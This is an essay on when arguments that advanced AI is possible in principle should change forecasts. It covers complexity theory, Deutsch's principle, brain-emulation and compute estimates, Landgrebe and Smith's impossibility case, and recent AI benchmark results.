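# When In-Principle Possibility Arguments Should and Should Not Change Beliefs About Advanced AI

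## What a possibility argument shows, and how far it can move a belief

An in-principle possibility argument treats the claim that no law of logic, mathematics or physics forbids something as a reason to expect it or prepare for it. Much of the debate about advanced artificial intelligence rests on such arguments. For example, people argue that human brains show that matter can think, so engineers can build thinking machines. They also argue that living cells show that molecular machines can exist, so somebody will eventually design better ones. People have made similar arguments about aeroplanes, nuclear power, quantum computers and warp drives. Some of those things now exist and some probably never will, although the possibility arguments for them looked much alike beforehand.

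The philosopher Daniel Dennett warned about possibility arguments in *Consciousness Explained* (1991). He wrote that one could in principle build a stainless steel ladder to the moon, or write down in alphabetical order every intelligible English conversation of under a thousand words. Nobody will ever do either. Dennett added that an impossibility in fact can be more interesting to a theorist than a possibility in principle.

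Jerry Fodor, another philosopher of mind, was ruder: "Flying pigs are also possible in principle; possible in principle bakes no bread." Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, put that line at the head of their case against the AI industry. They accept that thinking may be a form of computation. Their complaint is that AI researchers have taken this theoretical possibility for the practical feasibility of building a human-level mind, and then for its inevitability. (They also offer a theorem against the feasibility, which is a separate and much more contested matter.)

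The complaint about the inference is fair, whatever one thinks of the theorem. But Fodor's line is a bad general rule. In 1850 a passenger aeroplane was also possible only in principle, and anyone who dismissed it along with flying pigs was wrong.

### Four meanings of "possible"

People conflate at least four claims when they call something possible. The weakest is logical possibility, which requires only a description that doesn't contradict itself. A spaceship that overtakes a beam of light is logically possible. Something is physically possible if it is consistent with the laws of physics, however difficult or expensive it would be. The spaceship is physically impossible because, under special relativity, nothing with mass can travel faster than light. A problem is computable if some program can solve it in a finite number of steps, however many. Something is practically feasible if actual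 people or machines can achieve it with knowledge, materials, energy and time that they can get.

Dennett's own example shows how easily a writer can confuse these. A straight column of ordinary structural steel starts to give way under its own weight at a height of about three kilometres. The moon is about 384,000 kilometres away, and it moves. Tapering the column helps, and cables, thrusters or other supports might too, but it is far from obvious that physics permits the ladder, so "possible in principle" may mean only that the words make sense.

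Detecting a single graviton, the particle that would carry the force of gravity, is a clearer example of something possible in theory but not in practice. In *At the Frontier of Knowledge*, the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder (2010) cites a calculation that a detector the size of Jupiter could run for the lifetime of the universe without catching one, and that any improvement would make the detector collapse into a black hole. Other tests of the same physics would need a particle collider as large as the Milky Way.

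Hossenfelder distinguishes such cases from things that are not possible yet because some theory or data is still missing. In practice, the two can be impossible to tell apart for decades, since a field that is one idea short of success and a field that will never succeed both produce a long run of failures. She concludes that nobody can ever be certain which of the two they are looking at.

### Computable and tractable

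The most important gap for AI is between what is computable and what is feasible, and computational complexity theory treats this gap exactly. It studies how the resources needed to solve a problem grow with the problem's size, n. Scott Aaronson (2011) points out in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that nearly every problem people want to solve turns out to be computable, so the question is which ones a computer can solve efficiently. By convention, a method is efficient if the number of steps grows no faster than some polynomial, such as n², and inefficient if it grows exponentially, like 2ⁿ. A problem with an efficient method is called tractable.

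The table gives the number of steps for each kind of growth and the running time on a machine that does a billion steps a second.

| Size n | n² steps | Time | 2ⁿ steps | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 0.1 microseconds | 1,024 | 1 microsecond |
| 50 | 2,500 | 2.5 microseconds | about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 13 days |
| 100 | 10,000 | 10 microseconds | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 40 trillion years |

Better hardware hardly helps with the last column. A machine a thousand times faster lets n grow by only about ten in the same running time. This is why Aaronson treats such differences of quantity as differences of kind, like that between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book. He concedes that the polynomial rule is rough, because a method that took 1.00000001ⁿ steps would beat one that took n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps on any problem that anyone cares about. In practice, though, polynomial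 methods have usually been usable and exponential ones have not.

Aaronson's best illustration comes from a letter that the logician Kurt Gödel wrote to John von Neumann in 1956. It concerns the problem of deciding whether a mathematical statement has a proof of at most n symbols in some formal system. A computer can do this by checking all 2ⁿ strings of n binary symbols for a valid proof, but for n = 1,000 the stars will have burned out long before it finishes. Dennett's list of conversations has the same problem, since even a speaker with only two sensible choices at each word could produce roughly 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of them.

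But Gödel also saw that searching for proofs may be feasible even though checking every string is hopeless. There may be a much better method, and he thought it far from obvious how to show that there is none. A possibility proof that relies on a method needing an impractical amount of computation shows that the task needs at most that much, and leaves open whether a better method could need far less.

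VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that in November 2026 AI systems helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had gone unproven for 167 years. Logicians had known for most of a century that a machine could in principle find any formal proof that exists by trying strings of symbols in order. The AI systems did not find the proof that way, and knowing that it was possible would not have helped anyone guess the year.

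### How far a proof of possibility moves a forecast

One can put a number on how much such knowledge is worth. A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Let q be a person's credence that a thing is possible at all. Let r be the credence that somebody builds it by a certain date, on the assumption that it is possible. Nobody builds impossible things, so the forecast that the thing will exist by that date is

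forecast = q × r

A sound proof of possibility raises q to 1. It doesn't by itself change r, because r is already conditional on possibility. The forecast therefore rises by a factor of 1/q, to r.

Suppose r is 0.2. Someone who thought the thing as likely to be impossible as possible has q = 0.5, and a proof that it is possible should raise their forecast from 0.10 to 0.20. Someone who was already 95 per cent sure it was possible should go from 0.19 to 0.20, a change smaller than the uncertainty in r. A sceptic with q = 0.05 should go from 0.01 to 0.20, a twentyfold increase. The same proof can therefore matter a great deal to a sceptic and very little to someone who already accepted the possibility. Much of the bad temper in arguments about AI comes from one side repeating a point that the other granted long ago.

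The values of q and r depend on what "possible" means. If it means logically possible, q is close to 1 for almost anything one can describe, and all the doubt about physics, engineering and money belongs in r. If it means physically possible, some of that doubt moves into q. The forecast is the same either way, provided that nobody changes the meaning partway through. Someone who proves only logical possibility but updates as if they had proved physical possibility has made an unjustified update, usually without noticing.

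A real proof does not raise q all the way to 1 either. As Hossenfelder puts it, no proof is better than its assumptions, and the link between the mathematics and the world can always be doubted. She is writing about proofs that something cannot happen, but the point applies equally to proofs that something can. Learning only that something is possible can therefore multiply its probability by at most 1/q.

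Many arguments presented as possibility arguments also contain something that can move r, such as a method, a rate or a bound on cost. Gödel was considering a fast method when he told von Neumann that a machine able to settle his proof question in about n or n² steps would have consequences "of the greatest magnitude". He was right to reserve the phrase for the fast machine, since a slow one was already available. As an example of a rate, suppose a device needs a component a thousand times cheaper than today's, and the price halves every year. The wait is then about ten years. That claim may be wrong, but people can check it as the years go by.

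Suppose an argument of this sort raises the believer's r from 0.2 to 0.6. With q still at 0.95, the forecast rises from 0.19 to 0.57, whereas the pure possibility proof raised the same person's forecast by one percentage point.

A possibility argument can also lower a belief. The calculation about the Jupiter-sized detector doesn't make gravitons less likely to exist, but it reduces the chance of detecting one to almost nothing. Showing that a machine could do some task by exhaustive search may lower someone's forecast if they had assumed, without much thought, that the known method needed little computation.

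Possibility alone does change r in one indirect way. People do not attempt what they believe is impossible, and Hossenfelder notes that this belief, when mistaken, can itself halt progress. If a proof convinces funders and engineers who had written a project off, they start working on it, and it gets finished sooner. This effect depends on the beliefs of the people who would build it, so a forecaster should check whether they had in fact given up. If thousands of people are already working on a problem, another proof that it can be solved will not recruit many more.

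### Deutsch's principle and its missing date

David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and a pioneer of quantum computing, gives the most ambitious defence of possibility arguments. He holds that anything the laws of nature do not forbid is achievable, given the right knowledge.

Deutsch (2012) derives this in *Constructor Theory*. Suppose that no law of nature rules out a task, but something still prevents anyone from performing it. If the obstacle is a shortage of knowledge or wealth, which Deutsch calls "parochial", then more knowledge or wealth would remove it. If no knowledge could ever overcome the obstacle, that fact would itself be a law of nature, and the task would be forbidden, contrary to the supposition. So any obstacle to such a task must be parochial.

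Deutsch claims that physical law is the only barrier to solving problems. In *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism*, Falliblepieces uses this claim to answer the objection that Deutsch's view is empty because it amounts to saying that problems are soluble if we know how to solve them. That answer seems right, and the claim has some substantive consequences. If Deutsch is correct, Hossenfelder's middle category, things possible in theory but impossible in practice, disappears. The graviton detector that turns into a black hole would count as forbidden because the laws of gravity rule it out, and the collider the size of the Milky Way would count as achievable because it requires only enough wealth.

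The principle also requires sceptics to justify their claims. Deutsch lists old and current disputes about whether people could build aeroplanes, nuclear power stations, fusion reactors, quantum computers and molecular assemblers, and remarks that the participants argued from intuition rather than from fundamental theory. He says a valid argument for impossibility must ultimately rest on some law of nature. So anyone who claims that machines will never do a certain thing should say which law prevents it, and being unable to imagine how they could do it is not enough. This is a strong argument for people whose q is low for no stated reason, and it should raise their q considerably.

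However, it does not specify the resources involved. The word "parochial" covers a shortage of any size, from a screwdriver to a galaxy. Deutsch defines wealth as the set of transformations that someone could bring about without creating new knowledge, which is a reasonable definition but does not measure the resources those transformations would take. His framework can sometimes set a minimum. Turning a mass m of hydrogen into a larger mass M of gold takes at least (M − m)c² of energy, where c is the speed of light, or at least 9 × 10¹⁶ joules per kilogram of added mass. Deutsch presumes that no actual machine could come near that limit. The minimum rules out some budgets but does not help an investor judge whether any of the others would be enough.

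A possibility argument gives no date either, and here Deutsch would agree. In the extracts from his book *The Beginning of Infinity* that Sivers collects under the same title, he describes a fusion reactor as a matter of knowing how, but says that nobody can know the future growth of knowledge, though blind optimists and blind pessimists both claim to. Constructor theory, the physics programme he built around the distinction between the possible and the impossible, could not supply the missing probability even if it succeeded completely, since *Constructor Theory of Information* (2014), which he wrote with Chiara Marletto, excludes any reference to probability from the fundamental laws. It is also still a programme, which *Tests of constructor theory* (2026) presents as an attempt to find out which principles about information would outlast today's quantum formalism.

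Deutsch's principle also applies to tasks with a deadline and a budget, but it still assumes that the builder has the right knowledge. Eliason's *The Beginning of Infinity by David Deutsch* quotes a version that covers any transformation "to be performed in a given time with given resources", so a defender of Deutsch can apply it to the task "build this machine by 2040 for ten billion dollars". That task may be achievable for somebody who already has the right design, yet out of reach for everyone alive if the search for the design will take until 2060. A forecaster wants to know how long the search will take, and the phrase "given the right knowledge" assumes that the search is already over.

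Deutsch's own writing on AI shows how little the possibility settles. He argued in an essay published by the Oxford Martin School (2012) that artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do most or all of the intellectual work that people can do, must be possible. He based this on the universality of computation, which means that a general-purpose computer can emulate whatever physical objects do, brains included, "provided it is given enough time and memory". That proviso makes it a claim about what is computable. In the same essay he wrote that the field had made "no progress whatever" in six decades, but that perhaps "just a single idea" stood between it and success. He was certain that AGI was possible but said almost nothing about how far off it was. *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet* quotes a passage in which he rejected both the view that AGI was impossible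 and the view that it was imminent. Siskin, in *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, records the same view from a talk, that AGI is inevitable, very hard, and shows no sign of being close.

Other people equally sure of the possibility had named dates. According to American Heritage's *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*, Marvin Minsky, who ran the AI laboratory at MIT, declared in 1967 that researchers would substantially solve the problem "within a generation", and Herbert Simon promised machines able to do any human work by 1985. Both were wrong about the dates. Deutsch's verdict of no progress is also now hard to reconcile with machines that help to prove the Riemann hypothesis, even if one accepts his view that only a creator of new explanations deserves the name AGI. All three men had a q of about 1 but differed greatly over r, and they could not have used the argument they shared to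 work out who was closer.

### Possibility as a ground for precaution

People often make possibility arguments about AI to recommend preparation, and for that purpose a small r need not matter much. Suppose a factory owner thinks a certain accident has a 1 per cent chance of happening and would cost $10 million. A $20,000 valve would halve that chance, saving $50,000 on average, so the owner should buy it. If the chance were 0.1 per cent, the valve would save only $5,000 on average, and the owner should not buy it.

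The break-even point is 0.4 per cent, so the owner needs to know only that the chance very likely exceeds that, not whether it is 1 per cent or 3. A possibility argument with little other support can justify action when the stakes are high and the measures are cheap, because a rough forecast is then enough to act on. The argument is strongest against an owner who refuses the valve on the ground that the accident cannot happen. Once it has answered that objection, even a cautious guess at r may be enough to justify the valve.

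None of this makes the accident more likely. An owner who thinks the chance of an accident is 1 per cent before buying the valve should think it is 0.5 per cent afterwards. Listeners easily mistake "we should prepare for this" for "this will probably happen", and speakers sometimes don't correct them. The two statements need different support, so a person can consistently believe that a particular AI catastrophe is unlikely and that governments should spend money on preventing it.

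A possibility with no estimate of r supports very little, however high the stakes. For nearly every disaster that a precaution might avert, one can describe another, also physically possible, that the precaution might cause. If the mere possibility of an enormous loss were enough to justify a measure, it would justify every measure and its opposite. Singling out one danger requires evidence that bears on r, such as a known mechanism, a near miss, or a trend.

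In the extracts that Sivers collects, Deutsch himself argues against precaution. He observes that most of history's civilisations were destroyed, that nearly all of them could have survived with a little more knowledge, and that greater caution about innovation would have saved very few. A society that slows research to avoid one danger also delays knowledge that might protect it from others. This objection is strongest against measures that restrict research. Monitoring a risky technology, or paying a few people to work out what could go wrong with it, adds to knowledge and costs little, so a rough forecast can justify it. A ban on the technology sacrifices knowledge, so whoever proposes one needs a much better estimate of r than a proof of possibility can give.

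## The human brain as proof that general intelligence can be built

A human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and can learn a language, prove a theorem or plan a wedding. It is an existence proof of general intelligence, meaning an actual example that shows such a thing can exist. We know general intelligence is possible without deriving this from the laws of physics, because there are eight billion examples.

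Getting from brains to computers takes a further premise. The usual argument has three steps:

1. The brain is a physical system, and everything it does follows from the laws of physics.
2. A universal computer can simulate any finite physical system as closely as one likes.
3. So a universal computer can simulate a brain, and can therefore do whatever a brain does.

Step 2 is the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proposed that an idealised machine can compute anything a person could compute by following a mechanical procedure. Deutsch extended the idea to physical objects in 1985. He found that ordinary computers cannot meet his strict version of the principle for quantum systems, so he described a universal quantum computer that could. An ordinary computer can still approximate a quantum system's behaviour, but with the known general methods the number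 of steps grows exponentially with the number of particles.

The philosopher Chalmers (2010) turned the argument into a forecast in *The Singularity*. His premises are that the brain is a machine, that people will be able to emulate it within centuries, and that an emulation would be AI of at least human level. By emulation he means a simulation of the brain's internal processes detailed enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. He concludes that there will be human-level AI within centuries unless a disaster, a lack of interest or deliberate prevention stops it. He put the probability of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhere over one half, and said he would be surprised to see it within three decades.

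Chalmers also answers some well-known objections. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose holds that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can capture. But Penrose agrees that these processes are mechanical, so engineers might build an artificial intelligence that uses them, even if it wasn't a computer in the ordinary sense. The philosopher John Searle argues that a perfect emulation might still have no mind. Chalmers sets this aside by measuring intelligence purely by behaviour, because a machine that acted with far more than human intelligence would transform the world whether or not it understood anything.

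The weak point in the argument is the premise that people will have the capacity to emulate a brain before long. Chalmers supports it partly with the claim that a computer can simulate microphysical processes arbitrarily closely, but that has no bearing on whether achieving brain emulation will take a century or a billion years. He also observes that biology and computing keep advancing with no sign of a limit, which does bear on the date, though only loosely. In a footnote, he allows that a shortage of resources could count either as an unlucky circumstance or as a sign that people lacked the capacity. If emulating a brain took more energy than the sun gives out, the premise would be false even if the brain were computable.

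### What birds proved about aeroplanes

People use the brain to support three conclusions: that some physical system can think, that a digital computer can think, and that engineers can build such a computer soon. The brain by itself establishes only the first conclusion, and only for people who accept step 1. The second also depends on the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle or something like it, and the third depends on costs and the state of engineering.

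The argument from birds to aeroplanes had the same gaps. Anyone in 1850 could see that objects heavier than air could fly, but it did not follow that an object made of wood, cloth and metal could, since feathers and muscle might have been essential. Nobody could have learned from watching birds that powered flight would arrive in 1903. Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, remarks that people had foreseen heavier-than-air flight but not the year, and that two years beforehand some still thought it was fifty years away.

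The first successful aeroplanes got lift from a rigid wing and thrust from a propeller, rather than copying birds, which get both from flapping. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (Rapaport, 2024) quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin applying this lesson to AI: "We still don't understand feathers, but we can fly." Engineers matched the ability they wanted and left out others, such as landing on a twig or feeding on worms. Most of the serious disagreement is about how much of this carries over to brains.

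### Landgrebe and Smith's case for impossibility

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, October 2026) is the most determined recent attack on the brain argument. It defends their book-length case that AGI is mathematically impossible. Landgrebe and Smith are strict materialists, so they accept that a physical system can think. They also accept that a computer could reproduce the brain's dynamics given the right model, but they deny that anyone will ever have that model. Showing that the brain is purely physical therefore doesn't answer their objection.

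Landgrebe and Smith begin by pointing out that the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle is an unproven conjecture about physics. This is true, but nobody has proved the conservation of energy the way mathematicians prove theorems either. People rely on it because no exception has turned up. Landgrebe and Smith add that physics has only incomplete models of nature, which fit mostly artificial or idealised settings. That is a reason to hold the principle with a credence somewhat below 1. It would be a strong reason to reject the principle only if someone identified a process in the brain that a computer could not simulate.

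Their point about data is much better. In quantum mechanics an isolated system changes over a time t according to

U(t) = e^(−iHt/ħ)

where H, the Hamiltonian, encodes the energies of the parts and how they interact, and ħ is a constant of nature. To apply this formula to a brain, Landgrebe and Smith say, one would need H and the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, along with the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information. Nobody has these or can measure them. Merely storing one ordinary number for each particle would take almost a billion billion gigabytes. Anyone who hoped to build AI by recording every particle in somebody's head should give up.

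The rest of their case concerns learning and depends on a property called ergodicity. A process is ergodic if the average over one long history equals the average over all possible histories. Landgrebe and Smith borrow a non-ergodic example from the physicist Ole Peters. Each round multiplies a gambler's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The two multipliers average 1.05, so the average wealth of a large group of gamblers grows by 5 per cent a round. But a single gambler who wins as often as she loses multiplies her wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 every two rounds, a loss of about 5 per cent a round. After 100 rounds, the expected wealth is about 130 times the stake, but the typical gambler has half of one per cent of her stake left.

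Training adjusts a machine-learning system until its average error on a set of examples is small. This is evidence that its later errors will also be small if the later cases come from the same distribution, meaning that the same kinds of case occur as often as they did in training. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human intelligence and the world it acts in are both non-ergodic, so the cases a machine handles in use will always differ from its training examples, and a small training error doesn't guarantee that it will perform well on them.

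All this can be true without AGI being impossible, because a system can succeed without a guarantee that it will. Doctors, generals and parents also learn from a past that differs from the future, and they have no theorem proving that they will cope. The gambling example is also a problem for the argument, because a few lines of arithmetic completely describe that non-ergodic process. Landgrebe and Smith reply that such a simple example does not generalise to real complex systems. But then non-ergodicity alone does not rule out modelling, and the argument has to rest on the other properties of complex systems.

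Their own view of people makes the difficulty worse. They write that the human brain responds adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and that this ability is intelligence. If so, the brain is a physical system that already copes with an ever-changing world. They need to explain why no engineered system could do the same, and they can't cite the world's changeability as the reason, because brains cope with it too.

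Landgrebe and Smith are right about another possibility argument, sometimes offered in support of the one about brains, which relies on the universal approximation theorem. The theorem concerns neural networks, which are programs built from many simple connected units. For any continuous function on a bounded region, and any margin of error, some network with a single inner layer can reproduce the function within that margin. Enthusiasts infer that if intelligent behaviour is a function from inputs to outputs, some network can produce it. But the theorem doesn't establish how many units the network needs, or whether training on a finite amount of data will find the right settings. The inference also assumes that there is a fixed function to find. So the theorem removes one conceivable obstacle, that networks might be unable to represent intelligent behaviour, but leaves all the practical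 ones.

### Matching an ability without predicting a brain

Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher, was replying to the earlier book, but his main points also apply to the new paper. He says that the claim that nobody can model a complex system could mean that no known mathematical method works or that no method could ever work. Alan Turing proved a result of the stronger kind when he showed that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Rapaport says Landgrebe and Smith claim the same kind of impossibility for AGI, but their evidence is that present methods fail and that eminent physicists such as Feynman and Heisenberg thought a sufficiently radical advance in mathematics impossible. He also notes that a textbook on complex systems they cite as an authority describes such systems as algorithmic.

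AGI may not need the missing model. Rapaport distinguishes imitating what a system does from imitating how it does it, down to the internal steps. Human intelligence also covers a range, since no two people think alike, and a machine anywhere in that range would count without having to reproduce one person's brain. Landgrebe and Smith's book treats software emulation of the human neurocognitive system as the only route to human-level AI. Rapaport compares this to arguing that nobody can reach the moon because no ladder is long enough, even though a rocket can get there.

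Critics of the brain argument sometimes make a similar objection about the double pendulum, which is one pendulum hanging from the end of another. They say nobody can perfectly simulate even that, so simulating a brain is impossible. The motion is indeed chaotic, and a small error in the measured starting position grows exponentially. If the error grows tenfold every second, a measurement accurate to within a millionth of a metre could give a prediction that is wrong by a metre after six seconds. Measuring a million times more accurately would delay an error of that size by only six more seconds.

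But a second real double pendulum built to the same plans would not stay in step with the first either, and it would still be a double pendulum. A decent simulation swings, stalls and flips over much as a real one does, which is good enough unless somebody wants to know where one particular pendulum will be at a given time.

Like the pendulum, a brain is unpredictable in detail. Nobody can predict what a colleague will say in a meeting next month, and the colleague's identical twin would say something different, but this doesn't worry an employer who hires the twin. The pendulum objection therefore counts against a promise to forecast one brain's exact path, and may trouble people who want to copy a particular person, but it doesn't count against the claim that a machine could solve the problems people solve.

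Another of Landgrebe and Smith's objections fails at the same point. They say that even an exact simulation of a brain would reproduce only one trajectory of a non-ergodic system and would therefore inherit the forecasting problem. That seems right, but every living person is also one such trajectory. A simulation with all of a competent person's problems and the same competence would be human-level AI.

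### Computable in any medium, practical in a few

A more moderate position is that a computer could in principle run whatever processes make up human thought, but probably not in practice. The philosopher Chirimuuta (2026) gives the most careful version in *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence*. Philosophers have long called computation medium independent, since the same program can run on silicon, brass or water pipes. Chirimuuta replies that nobody could build a brass calculating engine large and fast enough to run Microsoft Word.

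Chirimuuta therefore proposes a stricter test. A system is *practically* medium independent if it has a formal description that accounts for everything the system is known to do and that people could feasibly implement in a fundamentally different material. A brain might fail this test because a description simple enough to run on silicon leaves out too much, while one that includes all the relevant chemistry takes too many resources to run.

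Chirimuuta expects the brain to fail because it evolved to save energy. If you send signals with your forearm using only two positions, up and down, each signal carries one bit of information. Using the whole range of angles lets it carry much more, but the code then depends on how arms move, and you can't easily transfer it to a candle or a flag. Brains use a lot of energy, and natural selection favoured those that used less, so she expects them to exploit every useful quirk of living cells, including the shapes of proteins and the chemistry of synapses, the junctions between neurons. She cites an estimate that the brain runs on about 17 watts, while a large computing cluster draws about 2 megawatts, more than 100,000 times as much.

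This is a good argument that silicon can't efficiently reproduce a brain's exact repertoire, but it is weaker as an argument about AI in general. Brains evolved under tight energy limits that don't bind a company that can afford megawatts of power. Simulating a mechanism can also take far more computing than doing its job some other way. For example, simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator takes a great deal of computing, while adding two numbers directly takes almost none.

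Chirimuuta limits her claim to human-like AGI, by which she means a system that has the whole integrated set of human capacities, including consciousness and understanding, because it approximates the brain's own algorithms. She concludes that this is not feasible on digital hardware, but allows that artificial neural networks may have, now or later, an "alien" form of processing that people might wish to call intelligence. She also acknowledges that neuroscientists disagree about how much chemical detail matters, and that nobody has yet worked out how much computation it would take to simulate the chemistry of a brain circuit. Her argument therefore doesn't rule out a machine that is useful without working like a brain, which may be all that some developers want.

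### What a brain costs

Brains do give a forecaster something that the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle doesn't, namely a set of upper bounds. General intelligence can fit inside a skull. It can run on about 20 watts, so a brain uses roughly 3,500 kilowatt-hours in its first twenty years, which at 15 cents each would cost about $525. It can also learn from a modest amount of language. Someone who hears or reads 30,000 words a day will have taken in about 220 million by the age of twenty, while large language models train on trillions. (A newborn's brain arrives with a good deal of structure already in place, thanks to evolution, so these bounds cover the running and teaching of a brain but not its design.)

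These figures hold for at least one arrangement of matter, and a digital computer may need far more. Even so, they distinguish general intelligence from Hossenfelder's graviton detector. Anyone who suspected that physics might require a machine as big as a city for general intelligence should drop that suspicion and raise r, the forecast given that the thing is possible.

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) tried to answer that question in FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) a computer performs each second. He wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, after consulting more than thirty experts.

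Carlsmith's preferred method estimates the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce what it can do. Suppose, for example, that a brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses, that each passes a signal between once every ten seconds and once a second, and that modelling the effect of one signal takes between 1 and 100 operations. Multiplying the low figures gives 10¹³ FLOP/s, and multiplying the high ones gives 10¹⁷. Carlsmith finds that range plausible. He thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would be enough, and puts the chance that more than 10²¹ is needed at under 10 per cent.

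Carlsmith checked the range in two other ways. He scaled up from parts of the nervous system that computers can already roughly imitate, such as the retina, and he calculated an upper limit on the brain's computing from its energy supply and the minimum energy that physics requires to erase a bit. He trusts these methods less than his main one, and warns that the experts he spoke to may have leaned towards low figures. Neuroscientists have reached no consensus, and the range spans a factor of 10,000, but it is still an estimate of the resources needed, which a bare possibility argument does not provide.

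Hardware with the estimated computing power already existed when Carlsmith wrote. A $10,000 chip could do about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, and Japan's Fugaku supercomputer, which cost about $1 billion, could do about 4 × 10¹⁷. Neither came close to human intelligence. Carlsmith says his estimates don't imply that human-level AI is near, because they assume the right software, which may be very hard to create. Even when engineers know how to produce the software by training, training takes much more computation than use. His example is an image-recognition network that needs about 10¹⁰ operations to classify a picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many.

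### Why the figures do not give a date

Forecasters have often used estimates of the brain's computing power to predict when human-level AI will arrive. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the brain does the equivalent of 10¹³ operations a second, projected that supercomputers would reach that speed by about 2010, and concluded that human-level AI would arrive at about the same time. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, close to his forecast, but human-level AI did not arrive around then.

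Yudkowsky, who has written about the future of AI since the 1990s, uses Moravec as the first example in an imaginary dialogue against this style of forecasting. He thinks AGI will probably be built at some point, because people keep working on a problem that brains prove to be soluble. But the date depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power it takes to build one at each level of knowledge. Only the first is easy to graph. Knowledge is hard to measure, and he says we know almost nothing about the relation between knowledge and the computing power required.

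Yudkowsky also tries to show that the method proves too much by comparing computation to energy. The brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody would infer that AGI should arrive once engineers can supply 20 watts to a computer, because computers and brains use energy in such different ways. They also use computation in very different ways, so he thinks the brain's FLOP/s figure is no better a guide to when AGI will arrive.

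Events since then have only partly supported this argument. Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's, drew on his work for a 2020 forecast of how much computation training a brain-scale AI would take and when developers could afford it. *Biological Anchors*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that she estimated a 10 per cent chance of "transformative" AI by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100. Yudkowsky wrote his dialogue largely in response to Cotra's report.

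*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 essay on the same blog, finds that AI improved mostly through more computation, as Cotra had assumed, but much faster than she expected. She forecast that effective computation, which counts both the amount available and how efficiently programs use it, would grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold. Closing a gap of twelve powers of ten would take 22 years at her rate and 12 at the observed one. Most of the error came from her estimate of how fast researchers would find more efficient methods, which she had admitted giving the least thought. With the observed rates, a later version of the model puts AGI in 2030.

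So Yudkowsky was right that the 2050s were too late, but the sudden change of method that he thought would invalidate such calculations had not arrived by the time of the essay. The brain figure wasn't the main problem either, since at 10.7-fold a year, Carlsmith's whole range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ corresponds to only about four years of progress. A forecaster can learn something from the brain by using it as a rough estimate of how far there is to go and measuring the rate of progress separately. Moravec measured how fast hardware was improving and assumed that software would keep up.

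### New theorems and paid work

By 2026 people could also observe what AI systems did. Landgrebe and Smith devote much of their paper to arguing that the systems' test scores mean less than they appear to. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems on which leading models scored about 80 per cent. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026, after its staff audited 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found material flaws in 59.4 per cent of them, including tests that rejected correct answers. The staff also found that models from several developers could reproduce some of the official solutions, presumably because those solutions were in their training data. On a harder successor that used unpublished code, leading models initially scored about 23 per cent.

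This is a fair complaint about that benchmark, and Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that a broken test does not show that the ability is missing. Rejecting correct answers would, if anything, make the models look worse than they were. But Landgrebe and Smith also predict that better tests will show that machines cannot cope with sequences of symbols absent from their training material.

VentureBeat's report on the Riemann hypothesis describes a sequence of that kind, in which AI systems helped to produce a proof in November 2026, a month after the paper appeared. Contaminated training data can't explain the result, because nobody had written a proof before. A judge's preference for long, confident answers can't explain it either, because a computer checked the proof line by line. The systems had certainly trained on earlier mathematics, including many techniques that a new proof might use,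 but so had every human mathematician who attempted one.

Landgrebe and Smith could still reply that mathematics has fixed, explicit rules, which puts it close to what they call logic systems, while their thesis concerns the open-ended world, where the rules shift. A theorem proved by a machine is also weak evidence of how often the machine succeeds, because people seldom hear about the problems it failed to solve. Ordinary work is therefore a better test of their thesis than mathematics.

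The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in a paper of that name in October 2025, measures something closer to ordinary work. It tests AI agents on real freelance projects that people had done for pay, and counts how often the result is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5 per cent. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, published on 9 November 2026, the AI company Anthropic reported that its new model Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 per cent at a high effort setting, compared with about 21 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

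The index is a benchmark, so developers could tune their models to it, and leaked answers are a concern that doesn't arise with new theorems. But it would take a lot of leakage to explain a rise from 2.5 to 41.3 per cent in about a year. The agents also still fail on most of the projects, and freelance projects come with a brief and an end point, unlike much other work. Landgrebe and Smith call for tests whose material is withheld from training and continually renewed, and they expect machines to fail them. Clients commission new freelance projects every day, so there is plenty of material for such tests.

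## Evolution as proof that blind search can find intelligence

A brain shows that an intelligent arrangement of matter exists, but not how hard such an arrangement is to find. Aaronson notes in a footnote that the mathematician Gil Kalai raised this worry with him. A program that converses like a person might exist and run efficiently, but finding it might take exponentially growing resources, so that no human could ever write it.

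People often answer this worry by pointing to evolution. Genes changed at random, and the changes that helped their carriers breed spread. This process produced people in about four billion years without any foresight. Engineers can look ahead, so the argument goes that they should be able to produce intelligence too, and much faster. The existence of brains raised q, whereas the argument from evolution, if it works, raises r, the forecast given that advanced AI is possible.

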